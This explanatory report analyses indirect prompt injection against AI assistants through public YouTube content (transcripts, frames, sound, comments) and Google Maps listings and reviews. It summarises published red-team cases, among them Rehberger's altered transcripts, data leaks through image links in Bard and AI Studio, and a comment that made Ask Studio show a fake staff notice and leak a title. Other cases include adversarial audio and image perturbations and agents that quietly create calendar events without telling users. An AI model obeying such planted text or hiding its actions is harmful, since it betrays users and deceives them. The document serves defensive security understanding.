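# Indirect prompt injection through public map and video content

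## How an assistant can mistake public content for instructions

In an indirect prompt injection attack, an attacker writes instructions into content such as a web page, email or map listing, and an AI assistant obeys them when it reads that content while serving someone else. An "assistant" here is a product, such as Google's Gemini, that uses a language model (a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next) to answer a user's requests, and that may also read outside content or act through other software. The attacker needs only a place to write instructions that the assistant will later read, not access to the assistant or the user's account.

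Google Maps and YouTube both carry a large amount of content from the public. Google says in its developer documentation that Maps has over 250 million places, and business owners and customers write much of the text about them. Anyone with an account can upload a video to YouTube.

### From the request to the reply

Suppose a user asks an assistant to find a restaurant nearby. The language model's training data on restaurants is out of date, so the assistant has to look them up. Google describes this process for Grounding with Google Maps, a feature that lets programmers connect Gemini models to Maps data. The model detects that the question concerns a place and calls the Maps tool. The tool searches much as a person would on Maps, using the user's coordinates for a "near me" question if the application has supplied them. It retrieves place information such as addresses, opening hours, photos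 and reviews. The model then writes an answer from this information and cites the sources on Maps.

A tool call is an action that the assistant takes through other software, and retrieval is the step in which it fetches outside content. Software outside the model does the fetching. Google's *Function calling with the Gemini API* explains that, with tools that programmers write themselves, the model only produces a function's name and input values. The programmer's application runs the function and sends the result back to the model for the final reply. For Maps, Google's own service does the lookup. The model's context is everything it receives when it produces a reply. At first, this is the user's question and the developer's standing instructions. After retrieval, it also includes whatever the tool returned.

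By that stage, the context for our restaurant question includes words that neither the user nor Google wrote. Google's description does not specify how much of each record reaches the model word for word, but an answer about restaurants would almost have to include their names.

The consumer version of Gemini has a further layer. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, describe one language model, the orchestrator, that plans a series of tasks and hands them to agents, which are components with their own tools. There are agents for Gmail, Google Calendar and smart-home devices, and others that can get information from YouTube and Google Maps. As guardrails, each agent keeps its working context to itself and passes only its output to the orchestrator, and only the orchestrator may launch another agent. These guardrails provide limited protection because the output carries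 the outside content. If the calendar agent reports the titles of tomorrow's meetings, those titles enter the orchestrator's context, along with any instruction that somebody wrote into a title.

### One sequence without a reliable marker

A restaurant's name or a line in a review can work as a command to an AI assistant. Older software had a similar problem, SQL injection, and largely solved it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares the two. In SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of a database command into a field on a web page, and a badly written site runs it. The solution is the parameterised query, in which the programmer sends the command and the user's text to the database separately. The database engine then never interprets the text as a command, however the attacker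 words it.

A language model has no such separation. It receives a single sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and computes which token is likely to follow. Inside the model, David C writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". The developer's instructions, the user's question and the restaurant's name are all part of that sequence, and all can affect what comes next. An instruction addressed to the assistant in a record looks much like the instructions the model was trained to follow.

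Developers wrap each stretch of text in role tags, which mark it as coming from the system, the user, the model itself or a tool. The model is supposed to use text in a tool tag but not obey it. To measure whether the tags work this way inside a model, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained small classifiers to estimate, from the model's internal activity, which role it assigns to a piece of text. For training, they wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags, so the classifiers could learn only from the effect of the tag. Then they took user messages from 200 real conversations and wrapped them in tool tags. A command in a restaurant record is in the same position, because it sounds like a user but is tagged as tool output.

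The estimated probability that the text came from a user stayed between 76% and 88% across four models, and the probability for "tool" never went above 20%. If the tags had determined how the models classified the text's source, the probability for "user" should have fallen to about zero.

This finding concerns internal representation, and a model could in principle represent a command wrongly and still decline to carry it out. Ye and colleagues therefore tried 1,000 times to make an assistant with file access send a file to an outsider. The attempts succeeded 2% of the time when the planted command registered least strongly as user text, and 70% of the time when it registered most strongly. This is decent evidence that the confusion affects behaviour. However, the four models in the role measurements had 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the researchers leave larger ones to future work.

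Not every imperative sentence in a record will take control of the assistant. In another of their experiments, all but one of the models followed a plain planted command in no more than 2% of attempts, and the exception did so in 26%. Ye and colleagues attribute this resistance to memorisation. The models saw common attacks in training and refuse text that resembles them. This protects a model only against attacks similar to ones it has seen. A model that ignored commands because they came from a tool would ignore unfamiliar ones as readily as familiar ones.

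*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) tested nine models and found that none had a dedicated mechanism for telling instructions from data. Rewording the prompts, optimising them automatically and training the models further all failed to separate the two reliably while keeping the model useful. *ASIDE* (2025) tries to build such a mechanism into the model by marking data tokens internally. A language model first represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and *ASIDE* rotates the embeddings of all tokens that count as data. The same word therefore has a different internal form in a retrieved record than in the user's request. Something outside the model has to decide which tokens are data, but this is easy for a Maps record because the application knows where the record came from.

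Opinions differ on how far repairs of this kind can go. David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fix prompt injection the way parameterised queries fixed SQL injection. He prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". (In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using privileges the outsider lacks, on the outsider's behalf.) He thinks developers should assume that the confusion will happen and limit the harm it can do. Ye and colleagues see a flaw in how current models represent roles, and leave open whether better design and training could remove it. Neither side claims that today's role tags are a security boundary.

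### Direct and indirect injection

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. Early work mostly concerned direct injection, in which the user is the attacker and types something into a chatbot to make it break its rules. In indirect injection the user is the victim, as Nassi, Cohen and Yair put it on their study's website. David C gives the example of a recruiter whose software uses a language model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in his CV instructing the model to approve him for interview. The recruiter has done nothing unusual, and the candidate has never accessed the recruiter's system. The hidden line is a planted instruction, the general name for text, images or sound that an attacker places in outside content.

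Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave the first full account of indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*, released in February 2023. They observed that people had until then assumed that a model's attacker is also the person prompting it. That assumption fails when a model retrieves outside content, because retrieval "blurs the line between data and instructions". An attacker can affect strangers' assistants by putting text where those assistants are likely to find it.

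Researchers tested indirect prompt injection on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which then ran on GPT-4, and on applications they built with OpenAI's models. In the sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser, Bing Chat could read the page the user had open, and it followed instructions on the page even when the user could not see them. It blocked certain prompts when a user typed them but not when they were in a page. In one session, the planted instruction was to find out the user's real name. When the user asked about tomorrow's weather, the assistant answered, then asked about his plans, his work, and whether he wrote under a pen name. Once it had a name, it pressed him to follow a link. The instruction specified the goal but not these steps.

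Greshake and colleagues were careful not to release anything harmful, which limits what their results can show. For the sidebar tests, they hid the instructions in pages they opened locally, so that no public search could find them. Their own applications returned content they had prepared. The experiments are good evidence of what an assistant of early 2023 would do after reading a planted instruction, but not of how likely a stranger's text is to reach it.

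### Targeted and untargeted attacks

How the text reaches the assistant depends on whom the attacker is after. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the victim and the intended outcome in advance, then sends the victim the planted instruction, for example in an email or a calendar invitation. Nassi and colleagues studied these as "targeted promptware attacks", using "promptware" to mean prompts engineered to behave like malware. The attacker needs little more than the victim's email address, and the attack starts when the victim asks the assistant about upcoming meetings or recent mail. Google Calendar lets users restrict which invitations appear automatically, which can hinder the attack, but Nassi and colleagues expect most people to keep the default setting.

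In an untargeted attack, the attacker leaves an instruction in public content for any assistant that happens to read it. He doesn't need a victim's address or access to an inbox. But he has less control, because he can't know whose assistant will read the instruction, when, or what that assistant can do. For example, an instruction to open the windows will fail if the user's windows only open by hand.

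In 2023, Greshake and colleagues distinguished passive delivery, in which the attacker places text in a public source and waits for a search to retrieve it, from active delivery by email. They also distinguished attacks on masses of people from attacks on particular individuals or groups. Public content can be used for targeted attacks too. Greshake and colleagues count people who search for certain topics among the possible targets, so an attacker can aim a public page at a group by choosing the page's subject. A map should allow similar targeting by location. If an assistant uses the user's coordinates to answer local questions, a listing next to a particular office building will come up mainly for people who ask from nearby.

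### The warning about "digital mines"

*Invitation Is All You Need!*, an August 2025 paper by Ben Nassi of Tel Aviv University, Stav Cohen of the Technion and Or Yair of the security company SafeBreach, is mostly about targeted attacks on Gemini. In the discussion near the end, the researchers warn of an untargeted variant of promptware that they expect next. It would operate as "digital mines", content that an attacker shares with anyone over Google Maps or YouTube and that triggers an indirect prompt injection when an assistant reads it.

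The researchers give the example of "a fraudulent restaurant listing with a name containing a hidden prompt". If a user asks Gemini for nearby restaurant suggestions, the hidden prompt could manipulate Gemini's responses and might lead to one of the outcomes the researchers had demonstrated by other routes.

This is a prediction. The paper's 14 attack scenarios against Gemini used calendar invitations, emails and shared documents, not map listings or videos. The outcomes listed on Nassi and colleagues' website don't include a Maps or YouTube attack either.

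The demonstrations support the prediction more strongly on where the text is planted than on how it reaches the user. The planted text was mostly in the titles of invitations and the subject lines of emails, short fields that Gemini reads out when a user asks what is there. A restaurant's name is a similar field, and the mixing of instructions and data doesn't depend on the text arriving by mail. Delivery is harder, however, because an attacker can send an invitation straight to the victim's calendar, while a fraudulent restaurant has to get onto Maps under a very odd name, stay there, and then come up when somebody asks.

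The demonstrations are also dated. Gemini then used models such as 2.0 Flash and 1.5 Pro, while Google's Maps documentation now lists models up to Gemini 3.7 Flash. In a statement printed in the paper, Google reported that it had since added user confirmations for sensitive actions and classifiers meant to catch planted instructions. Nassi and colleagues scored all 14 of their scenarios for likelihood and impact, but did not score the restaurant listing.

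## How YouTube videos carry instructions to an assistant

Nassi, Cohen and Yair's warning about digital mines covered YouTube as well as Google Maps. More than two years earlier, in May 2023, a security researcher added a few lines of instructions to the transcript of one of his own videos, and ChatGPT followed them. Others have since planted instructions in video frames, sound and comments.

A YouTube video has a title, a description, captions, comments, pictures and a soundtrack, and different people can supply each of these. An assistant may read only one or two of them, so an instruction in the captions has no effect on an assistant that reads only the comments.

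### Who writes each part, and what reads it

The uploader writes a video's title and description. Viewers see the title wherever the video appears, so a command there would immediately look odd. A command is easier to hide in a long description, because YouTube folds most of it away until the viewer opens it. The calendar attacks on Gemini worked through short titles, which suggests that an assistant reading out a list of videos could also follow a command planted in a title, though no one has shown this on YouTube.

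Captions are the timed text of what people say in a video, and YouTube also displays them as a transcript. YouTube generates them automatically for many videos, but the channel's owner can edit or replace them, and the new text need not match the speech. A viewer who watches with captions off doesn't see this text. The owner can also let another user edit the captions by assigning them the Subtitle Editor role, which *Exploiting YouTube's Permission Model* (prakhar0x01, 2025) describes.

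Anyone with an account can comment on a video unless the owner has turned comments off, so an attacker doesn't need their own channel or audience. Viewers can see the comments, but on a popular video they may miss one odd comment among thousands.

The uploader also controls the pictures and the sound, and can put instructions in on-screen text or speech. Anyone watching can see or hear them, but this offers limited protection because people often ask for a summary so that they don't have to watch.

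In 2026, YouTube's own tools read different parts of a video page. Ask Studio, an assistant for people who run channels, summarises the comments on their videos. Another creator tool drafts replies to comments, according to 404 Media's *YouTube enhances comment section with AI generated nonsense*, so it must read them too. Ask YouTube, a new search feature, takes viewers to the part of a video that answers their question, according to Semafor's *How YouTube is navigating an AI tightrope*. To do this, it needs some record of what happens at each point in the video, which could come from the captions, the pictures or both.

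Outside YouTube, some assistants take audio or video directly. In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) list online videos among the material that people upload or refer to when using systems such as Google's Gemini Live. They also say that agents users run themselves, such as OpenClaw, can fetch audio and video from web pages automatically. None of this shows which parts of a YouTube video Gemini receives when a user asks about it. A test against one assistant is therefore weak evidence about another, even if both can read YouTube videos in some form.

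### The altered transcript

In May 2023 OpenAI began releasing plugins, which let ChatGPT call outside services. One of them, VoxScript, could fetch the transcript and description of a YouTube video. When a user gave ChatGPT a video's address and asked for a summary, the plugin returned this text and ChatGPT summarized it.

Embrace the Red's *Indirect Prompt Injection via YouTube Transcripts*, a post by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, appeared within days. Rehberger had added text to the end of the transcript of one of his own videos, a short promotional clip, instructing the assistant to print a fixed line, call itself Genie and tell jokes. Nobody speaks these instructions in the video, but when ChatGPT summarised it, ChatGPT took on the Genie character. Rehberger concluded that whoever owns the transcript "takes control of the chat session".

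Two people repeated the test soon afterwards and got different results. Avram Piltch, the editor-in-chief of Tom's Hardware, describes his test in the site's article *ChatGPT Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via YouTube Transcripts*. He asked ChatGPT several times to summarise Rehberger's video, and in about 20% of attempts it added a joke to the end of the summary. It usually did not call itself Genie, and it never printed the fixed line.

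The lawyer Ralph Losey had much more consistent results. In *Testing a Red Team's Claim of a Successful "Injection Attack" of ChatGPT-4* (2023), he reports running the test multiple times on 18 May and again early on 19 May. The Genie introduced himself and told the same joke every time. The fixed line never appeared for him either.

Language models can answer the same request differently each time, but chance is a poor explanation for a gap this large. If the true success rate was 20%, five successes in a row would happen about once in 3,000 tries. This is only a rough guide, because Losey doesn't say how many attempts he made. A change to ChatGPT or the plugin seems more likely to me, and Losey thought somebody had patched the vulnerability shortly after his last test. If Piltch tested after a partial fix, both men could be right.

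Piltch had limited control over ChatGPT in his other experiments. After he edited the transcripts of videos on his site's channel, ChatGPT added a joke to its summary of a graphics card video and ended its summary of an old laptop video with lines from a Rick Astley song. But he could not get it to print specific text, use emojis, skip the summary or tell a particular kind of joke. He also could not get ChatGPT to follow any planted instruction through Video Insights, another plugin that read YouTube videos in the same way.

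The planted text could sometimes add something to the end of a summary through one plugin, which is well short of taking control of the session. But it showed that text in a transcript, which Piltch points out most viewers never look at, could reach a stranger's assistant and change its reply.

### The same videos, a different assistant

Rehberger had also tried his video on Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. Bard couldn't load the transcript and either made things up or referred to other videos. An attacker who tested such a video on Bard in May would have concluded that it didn't work against Google's users.

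By September, Google had given Bard a feature called Extensions, which let it use YouTube and the user's email and documents. In Embrace the Red's *Hacking Google Bard*, published that November, Rehberger recounts that when he asked Bard to summarize some of his older videos, it followed the instructions in them.

The instructions Rehberger used against Bard were already on YouTube. They began to work when Google released an assistant that could read them, so he did not have to upload anything new. An attacker who uses public content can wait for such a release, while one who emails a single person usually can't.

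Rehberger later showed that Bard could leak a user's conversation to an outsider through an image link. The instruction for that leak came from a Google Doc. A video could probably have carried it too, since text from documents and video transcripts ends up in the same context, but he didn't demonstrate this. He reported the leak on 19 September 2023, and Google confirmed the fix a month later. Bard still displayed images afterward, and Rehberger guessed that Google was now filtering private data out of image addresses. Such a filter would stop the leak but wouldn't make Bard any less likely to follow instructions in a transcript.

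### Text inside the picture

In August 2024 Rehberger put an instruction in the frames of a video rather than in text such as captions or documents. His target was Google AI Studio, a website where developers try out Gemini models. Embrace the Red's *Google AI Studio* mostly describes an attack that uses a text file. An employee uploads a batch of performance reviews for analysis, one review contains a planted instruction, and the assistant sends summaries of the others to an outside server through image links. Rehberger then tried the video version, which caused the same leak when Gemini analysed it.

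Google's official reporting channel gave him no date for a fix, so he tagged a Google employee, Logan Kilpatrick, on X. Within 24 hours, AI Studio had stopped loading the images and displayed the underlying text instead. As with Bard, this closed the route for leaking data, but a model that reads words in a video frame can still wrongly treat them as a request.

A filter that searches a video's transcript for suspicious commands will miss a command that appears only in the frames. *Walking the Embedding Space* (2026) points out that the defences developers use in practice, such as classifiers that detect instructions, work on text and don't examine the pixels of an accompanying image.

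### How a picture or a sound can contain an instruction

A model that accepts pictures passes each one through an encoder, which converts it into embeddings like those the model uses for words. Sound goes through a similar step. The model processes these embeddings in the same sequence as the word embeddings, so a command in a picture or recording can also affect the reply.

An attacker can exploit this simply by writing a command across the image or speaking it in the recording. The model has to be good enough at reading or listening to understand it, and people can notice it. There is also a less obvious method. Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, altered images and recordings so that they contained no readable or audible command, yet led a model to produce text of the attacker's choosing. (Ben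 Nassi, who later co-wrote the warning about digital mines, was one of the four researchers.)

The attack adapts a standard technique, the adversarial example, in which someone makes a calculated change to an input to change a model's output. Given an image x and some text y that the attacker wants the model to write, he looks for a change δ that makes the model as likely as possible to answer with y when it receives x + δ and a question about the picture. He starts with a small change, measures how far the model's output is from y, uses the model's internal weights to work out which pixel adjustments would bring it closer, and repeats this many times. Because he doesn't know what the user will ask, he uses plausible questions, such as a request to describe the image.

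This gives the attacker control of one reply. To influence later replies too, Bagdasaryan and colleagues made the model output an instruction, phrased as though the model had decided to follow it. The instruction appears in the model's first answer and becomes part of the conversation history, so the model follows it in later replies. In one example, LLaVA, an open model, talked like a pirate while still answering questions about the picture correctly. In another, an altered sound made PandaGPT keep mentioning Italy.

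These were proofs of concept on two small open models, and the researchers published no success rates. They needed full access to each model's weights. They did not try to make the changes imperceptible, and the user could see the instruction in the first reply.

Researchers first tried writing commands on an image or speaking them in a recording, but neither LLaVA nor PandaGPT obeyed. Those models apparently couldn't read or hear well enough, and later models read much better. By August 2024, Gemini was acting on ordinary text in Rehberger's video frames, without calculated changes to the pixels.

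### Tests on models that take video and sound

*ARGUS* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured how often plain commands work in video. For 1,000 test questions about short clips, the researchers inserted a command at the start, middle or end of each clip, shown for three seconds as black text on a white background. For another 1,000 questions about audio recordings, they inserted a synthetic voice reading a command. The command was always to print a string of random characters. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the string appeared in the reply.

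The random string makes for a clean measurement, because no model would produce it by accident. Lu and colleagues also checked how often each model still answered the user's question correctly:

| Model | Medium | Obeyed planted instruction | Correct answers, original file | Correct answers, altered file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Video | 28.2% | 37.6% | 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Video | 15.4% | 45.6% | 41.8% |
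| Kimi-Audio-7B | Sound | 12.6% | 65.7% | 45.6% |
| Qwen2-Audio-7B | Sound | 6.4% | 49.7% | 28.2% |

These are small open models, so we can't infer from the results how often a current commercial assistant would follow planted instructions. The newer Qwen video model followed them about half as often as the older one, which is mildly encouraging. The audio results are less encouraging. Qwen2-Audio rarely followed the inserted voice, but its share of correct answers fell by more than 20 percentage points. Evidently, a planted instruction can make a model's answer wrong even when the model doesn't follow it.

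Lu and colleagues found that the simplest defence, a warning in the prompt, was unreliable. A general warning about injected instructions reduced the attack rate slightly for both video models but more than doubled it for Kimi-Audio, from 12.6% to 27.9%. Telling the video models to ignore instructions in the video made both follow them more often. The researchers suspect that such warnings draw the model's attention to the planted text. Their own method, ARGUS, detects an injection from the model's internal activity and then steers that activity towards following the user. It reduced the attack rate to 0.2% or less in all four cases. ARGUS needs access to the model's internals, which Google has for Gemini but a plugin developer doesn't. The researchers also tested it against only one kind of planted instruction, which was plainly visible or audible, so this was a fairly easy test.

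Calculated changes to a recording can work much better than an inserted voice. Chen and colleagues revived the 2023 approach, altering a recording so that the model writes the attacker's instruction into its own reply and then acts on it. They made the changes resemble natural reverberation so that listeners would have little reason to suspect anything. Across 13 models and six kinds of misbehaviour, average success rates ranged from 79% to 96%, even for user requests that the attack had not been prepared for.

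The attacker again needs a model's weights. This is less of an obstacle than in 2023, because companies now often release open models closely related to the ones they sell. Chen and colleagues also got commercial voice agents from Mistral AI and Microsoft Azure to run sensitive searches, download files from the attacker and email out user information.

How well these results apply to YouTube depends on what the assistant receives. If it gets only the transcript, a subtle change to the sound never reaches it. If it gets the audio, the change still has to survive YouTube's compression. Chen and colleagues generated their audio locally for the commercial tests, so their success rates don't account for that compression. Anyone can hear a plainly spoken command, but it should survive compression, and YouTube's automatic captions may even turn it into text for an assistant that can't process audio.

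In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested attacks that use sound from a different source. Their attacker plays a disguised command near someone speaking to a voice assistant, so that the command and the speech overlap. They generated 2,160 attack recordings and tested 11 assistants in a simulated environment. Attacks on a preview version of Gemini 3 Pro, a commercial model, succeeded 69.10% of the time on average.

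I would not read this as a success rate for YouTube soundtracks, because the user's own requests in this test also arrive as sound, so the assistant has to treat some of what it hears as commands. In Lu and colleagues' tests, the models only had to answer questions about the recording, and they obeyed instructions in it much less often. Liu and colleagues caution that a tool call in their simulation doesn't prove a real product would do the same. Their result does show that a large commercial model can act on a voice other than the user's.

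### Comments and YouTube's assistant for creators

The most recent demonstration needs only a comment, with no special sound, picture or video. In *Leaking YouTube Creators Private Videos*, the bug hunter javoriuski (2026) reported in May that a comment could steer Ask Studio, the assistant in YouTube Studio, where creators manage their channels. When a creator asks what viewers are saying, Ask Studio reads the comments and summarises them.

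After a few attempts, javoriuski wrote a comment that got Ask Studio to put an official-looking notice at the top of its summary. The comment was disguised as a message from YouTube's staff and included a request for the notice. The creator would see a warning from YouTube's own assistant, with no sign that a stranger had written it.

The creator doesn't have to think of asking about comments, because YouTube Studio suggests questions, and according to javoriuski, clicking one passes the comments to the assistant. A creator who reads every new comment may still miss the attack, because YouTube doesn't send another notification when someone edits an old comment.

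According to javoriuski, whose account is the only public source for Google's position, Google replied that this was not a security bug and that it would not track the issue. It said the attack "required social engineering", which means tricking a person rather than a machine.

javoriuski then built a more serious version. Ask Studio can see a channel's private videos as well as its public ones. The new comment made it add a link to its reply, with the title of one of the channel's videos built into the address. When the creator clicked the link, the title arrived at javoriuski's server. Despite the name of the post, no private video leaked, only a title. For someone with an unannounced project, that could still be damaging. Google's answer stayed the same.

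Google's position has some merit, because no data leaves the channel unless the creator clicks. In the Bard and AI Studio cases, which Google fixed, the browser sent data out automatically by loading an image. Google may treat leaks that require a click differently from those that don't, which would explain all three decisions, but this is my reading and Google hasn't given it as a reason.

I find javoriuski's side more persuasive, because the creator was tricked only after the assistant had been. In ordinary social engineering, a stranger has to win the victim's trust, but here the creator never deals with the stranger. The link appears in an answer from YouTube's own assistant, on YouTube's own site, so advice to be wary of links from strangers doesn't help.

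The evidence so far is one researcher's account, which includes no success rate. javoriuski proposes passing comments to the model as untrusted data, with clear role boundaries. Ye and colleagues' experiments suggest that role tags alone would not be enough, because the tags had little effect on how the models they studied identified the speaker. A narrower fix would be to stop Ask Studio from displaying links to outside sites. The false notice would still appear at the top of the summary, but the title of an unreleased video could not leak through a link.

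## How Google Maps listings and reviews carry instructions to an assistant

Nobody appears to have published a working injection for Google Maps, unlike YouTube, since Nassi and colleagues warned of fraudulent restaurant listings in August 2025. Whether one would work depends largely on how place data reaches the model.

In the 2023 tests, ChatGPT's plugin gave it the text of a video's transcript. With Maps, Google often uses a model to summarize what people have written before an assistant sees it, and the summary may omit a command in a review. A command in a restaurant's name is more likely to reach the assistant, because an assistant can hardly recommend a restaurant without naming it.

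### Who writes each part of a listing

Whoever registers a business on Google Maps, real or fraudulent, supplies its name, category and description. The category comes from a list that Google maintains, so an attacker can't write a sentence there. The description has room for several sentences. The name is short, but short calendar titles have carried commands to Gemini. Fraudsters created listings for other purposes long before assistants could read Maps. Fortune (2017) described people who posed as real restaurants or hotels to get a listing.

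An attacker may not need their own listing, because users can propose new names for existing places. Pranksters and protesters have done this for years, and in 2016 a New York building was renamed "Dump Tower". According to Android Authority's *Google Maps taps Gemini to crack down on political vandalism* (2026), Google now uses Gemini to check proposed names for social and political commentary before they go live. A command to an assistant doesn't fit either category, though Gemini might still reject such a strange name. Because Gemini has to read the name to judge it, an attacker could also try to use the name to mislead Gemini during the check.

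Anyone with a Google account can write a review several paragraphs long, and both owners and customers can add photos. A photo of a sign or menu could contain a written command, much like the video frames that fooled Gemini in 2024, but only an assistant that examines the photo would read it.

### Gemini and the features inside Maps

According to Nassi and colleagues, the Gemini assistant has an agent for Google Hotels as well as one for Maps, though the available agents differ between phones and the web. Gemini is also built into Maps itself. *5 Things To Ask Gemini For Better Google Maps Results* (Adorno, 2026) describes Ask Gemini as a feature of the app that helps people find a place and learn small details about it.

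If a user asks either assistant for somewhere to eat and the fraudulent restaurant is among the results, its name probably enters the context, including any text the attacker added. In the Gemini assistant, the Maps agent gets the name before the orchestrator does, so it could shorten a name that runs on into a command. But some real businesses have slogans or whole sentences for names, so the agent can't reliably tell where a name should end.

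Reviews are less certain to reach the assistant intact. An assistant may not need review text to find the nearest pizzeria, but it probably does to judge whether a restaurant is quiet enough for a meeting. Google's developer documentation gives a better idea of what happens to reviews in the second case.

### Google's services for developers

Google sells two services that supply Maps data to language models. Grounding with Google Maps works only with Gemini models. Maps Experience agent tools, formerly Maps Grounding Lite, works with any model that can use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside software. Developers can also call this second service directly.

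Google Cloud's *Grounding with Google Maps in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* includes a sample answer about a restaurant called "The Italian Place". The name appears at the start of the answer and again in its list of sources. Google requires developers to make these sources available to the user and to display each title as supplied. If a restaurant's name were a command, a user could therefore notice it. But the command would already be in the model's context by then, and developers may require a click to show the source list.

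Reviews contribute what Google calls insights. Google Cloud suggests asking what reviewers say about a restaurant's marinara sauce, or about the noise and wifi in a café. The answers can be quite specific, so a claim that only a few reviewers make could reach the user. But a model that extracts only relevant facts would leave out a command in a review, because the command doesn't help answer the question.

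Google's *Maps Experience agent tools* explains that a search with these tools returns an AI-generated summary of up to five places, along with identifiers, coordinates, links and attributions. The restaurant's name reaches the assistant inside that summary, so the model that writes the summary could remove a command from the name.

These summaries leave out insights from reviews by default. A developer can turn the insights on or allow the assistant to do so. Google recommends them for questions about atmosphere, signature dishes and visitor tips, so a user's ordinary question about a restaurant can determine whether anything from the reviews reaches the model. Including them doubles the list price from $7 to $14 per 1,000 requests, which gives developers some reason to restrict the option.

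Google's *MCP Reference* contains the instructions an assistant receives with the search tool. They cover how to phrase a search, when to pay for more detail and how to credit the source. They include no warning that strangers may have written parts of the result. Adding one might not help much, since Lu and colleagues found that warnings sometimes made models follow planted instructions more often.

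### What a summary removes

Google also offers developers ready-made summaries of a place's reviews, labelled "Summarized with Gemini". In Google's *AI-powered review summaries*, the example for a New York dumpling restaurant covers the food, portions, prices, service and staff in 30 words. If one review out of several hundred contained a command, the summary would probably leave it out. But summaries can include minority opinions. The one for a Seattle hotel mentions that some reviewers found the rooms noisy.

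The fraudulent restaurant is a harder case. It is new, so the attacker may have written every review, and a summary that uses only reviews would then be based entirely on the attacker's text. Google might decline to summarise a place with so few reviews. It also offers these summaries only in English, Japanese, Portuguese and Spanish, and in certain countries. For other languages and countries, a developer who wants to use reviews may have to use the original reviews.

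The language model that writes the summary has to process an attacker's command before it can leave it out. If the model follows the command, the attacker's message becomes part of the summary, and the assistant receives it as Google's text. YouTube's Ask Studio followed a command planted in a comment in this way. Although Ask Studio is a different Google product, the attack is good evidence that summarising doesn't reliably neutralise a command.

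Shorter summaries leave an attacker less room for instructions. Google's *AI-powered place summaries* gives one-line examples, such as a description of a salon that mentions haircuts, colouring and blowouts. Google had earlier tested descriptions that drew on reviews among other sources and averaged about 400 characters, enough for several sentences of instructions. One line hardly has room for both a command and a plausible description of the salon.

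### Agents that read the original record

Many third-party agents get their data from the Places API, an interface that lets a developer's program look up places on Google Maps. The developer chooses which fields to request. In the dumpling example, the program requests the restaurant's display name and review summary, and the API returns the name word for word alongside the Gemini-generated summary. It would return the fraudulent restaurant's name word for word too.

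A developer can request the original reviews instead. The interface returns at most five per place, sorted by relevance, according to JustReview (2026), a software vendor that handles Google reviews. If the fraudulent restaurant has five or fewer reviews, the agent could receive all of them. At an established restaurant, a planted review would have to rank among the five most relevant, which the attacker can't easily arrange. Google has also let developers request the most recent reviews, which would include a new planted review until newer ones replaced it. Developers who want more reviews can use a scraping service such as SerpApi, which can return up to 20 per page after the first page.

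The owner's description may be less useful to an attacker than it looks. Google's *Find Place (Legacy)*, which covers an older version of the interface, lists reviews and an editorial summary among the fields about a place's atmosphere, but not the owner's description. An agent that opens the business's website could still find instructions there, as in an ordinary web attack.

Some agents don't need reviews. For example, Glama's *search_places* describes a tool by an outside developer that returns names, addresses, ratings and other details of nearby places. Leaving out reviews removes the longest free text that strangers can write, but a place's name can still carry instructions.

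Automated security audits have flagged this exposure in add-ons that connect agents to Maps. Snyk's *google-maps* (2026) rated one add-on medium risk in April because it retrieves public place details and reviews for the agent to read. Snyk warned that this text could influence the agent's recommendations or next actions.

Gen Agent Trust Hub's *google-maps* (2026) rated what appears to be a different add-on as low risk in February. This add-on passes place data into the agent's context without cleaning the outside text or marking where it begins and ends. But it can only handle text and display results, so it can't write files, send data over the network or run arbitrary code. These limits protect less if the same agent has other add-ons that can do those things, because a command in a place name could prompt the agent to use them instead.

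The audits show that strangers' text can reach these agents, which is already clear from what the add-ons do, but neither reports an attempted attack. Snyk and Gen sell security products, so they have a commercial interest in finding risks.

### Tests with reviews and invented restaurants

Testing an attack on the live map is awkward because a restaurant with instructions planted in its name could come up for any stranger who asks about places nearby. A researcher who alters the transcript of his own video mostly affects people who look for that video. The risk to strangers may be one reason for the lack of published demonstrations on Maps, so their absence is weak evidence of safety.

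AgentDojo is a test environment in which an agent uses imitation tools, such as email, a calendar and a travel service. *Where You Inject Matters* (2026) lists 13 places in AgentDojo where an attacker could plant instructions, including a restaurant review and a hotel review.

*AgentSentry* (2026), which proposes a defence, describes an AgentDojo case in which hotel reviews contain a planted command. The user is planning five days in Paris and London and wants the highest-rated hotel in each city within a budget of $500 a day. The agent can't ignore the records that contain the command, because they also contain the ratings it needs. The agent, running on the model Qwen3-Max, made tool calls consistent with ordinary hotel planning. The command affected only the final answer, so a monitor that watched for suspicious tool calls would have missed it.

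In a similar travel task in *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026), the agent fetched the ratings and reviews of hotels in Paris, then followed a planted instruction to create a calendar event for booking a room at another hotel. Its reply recommended hotels in Paris and London and gave a total price of $720. It didn't mention the calendar event, so a user who read only the reply, and not the tool calls, would have no reason to suspect anything.

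These are individual examples, and *AgentSentry* presents its case as an illustration, not an estimate of how often such attacks succeed. The examples are also closer to an agent that requests the original reviews through the Places API than to Google's services that summarise reviews. Still, they show that a model can obey a command in a review while completing the user's task.

An injection's success can also depend on which part of a record contains it. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) tested agents on an imitation professional network. Across three open models, instructions in a profile's "About" section succeeded 52% of the time when the user specified only a goal, and 59% when the user directed the agent to that section. For one of the models, LLaMA 4 Maverick, nearly all the successful injections were in the "About" section.

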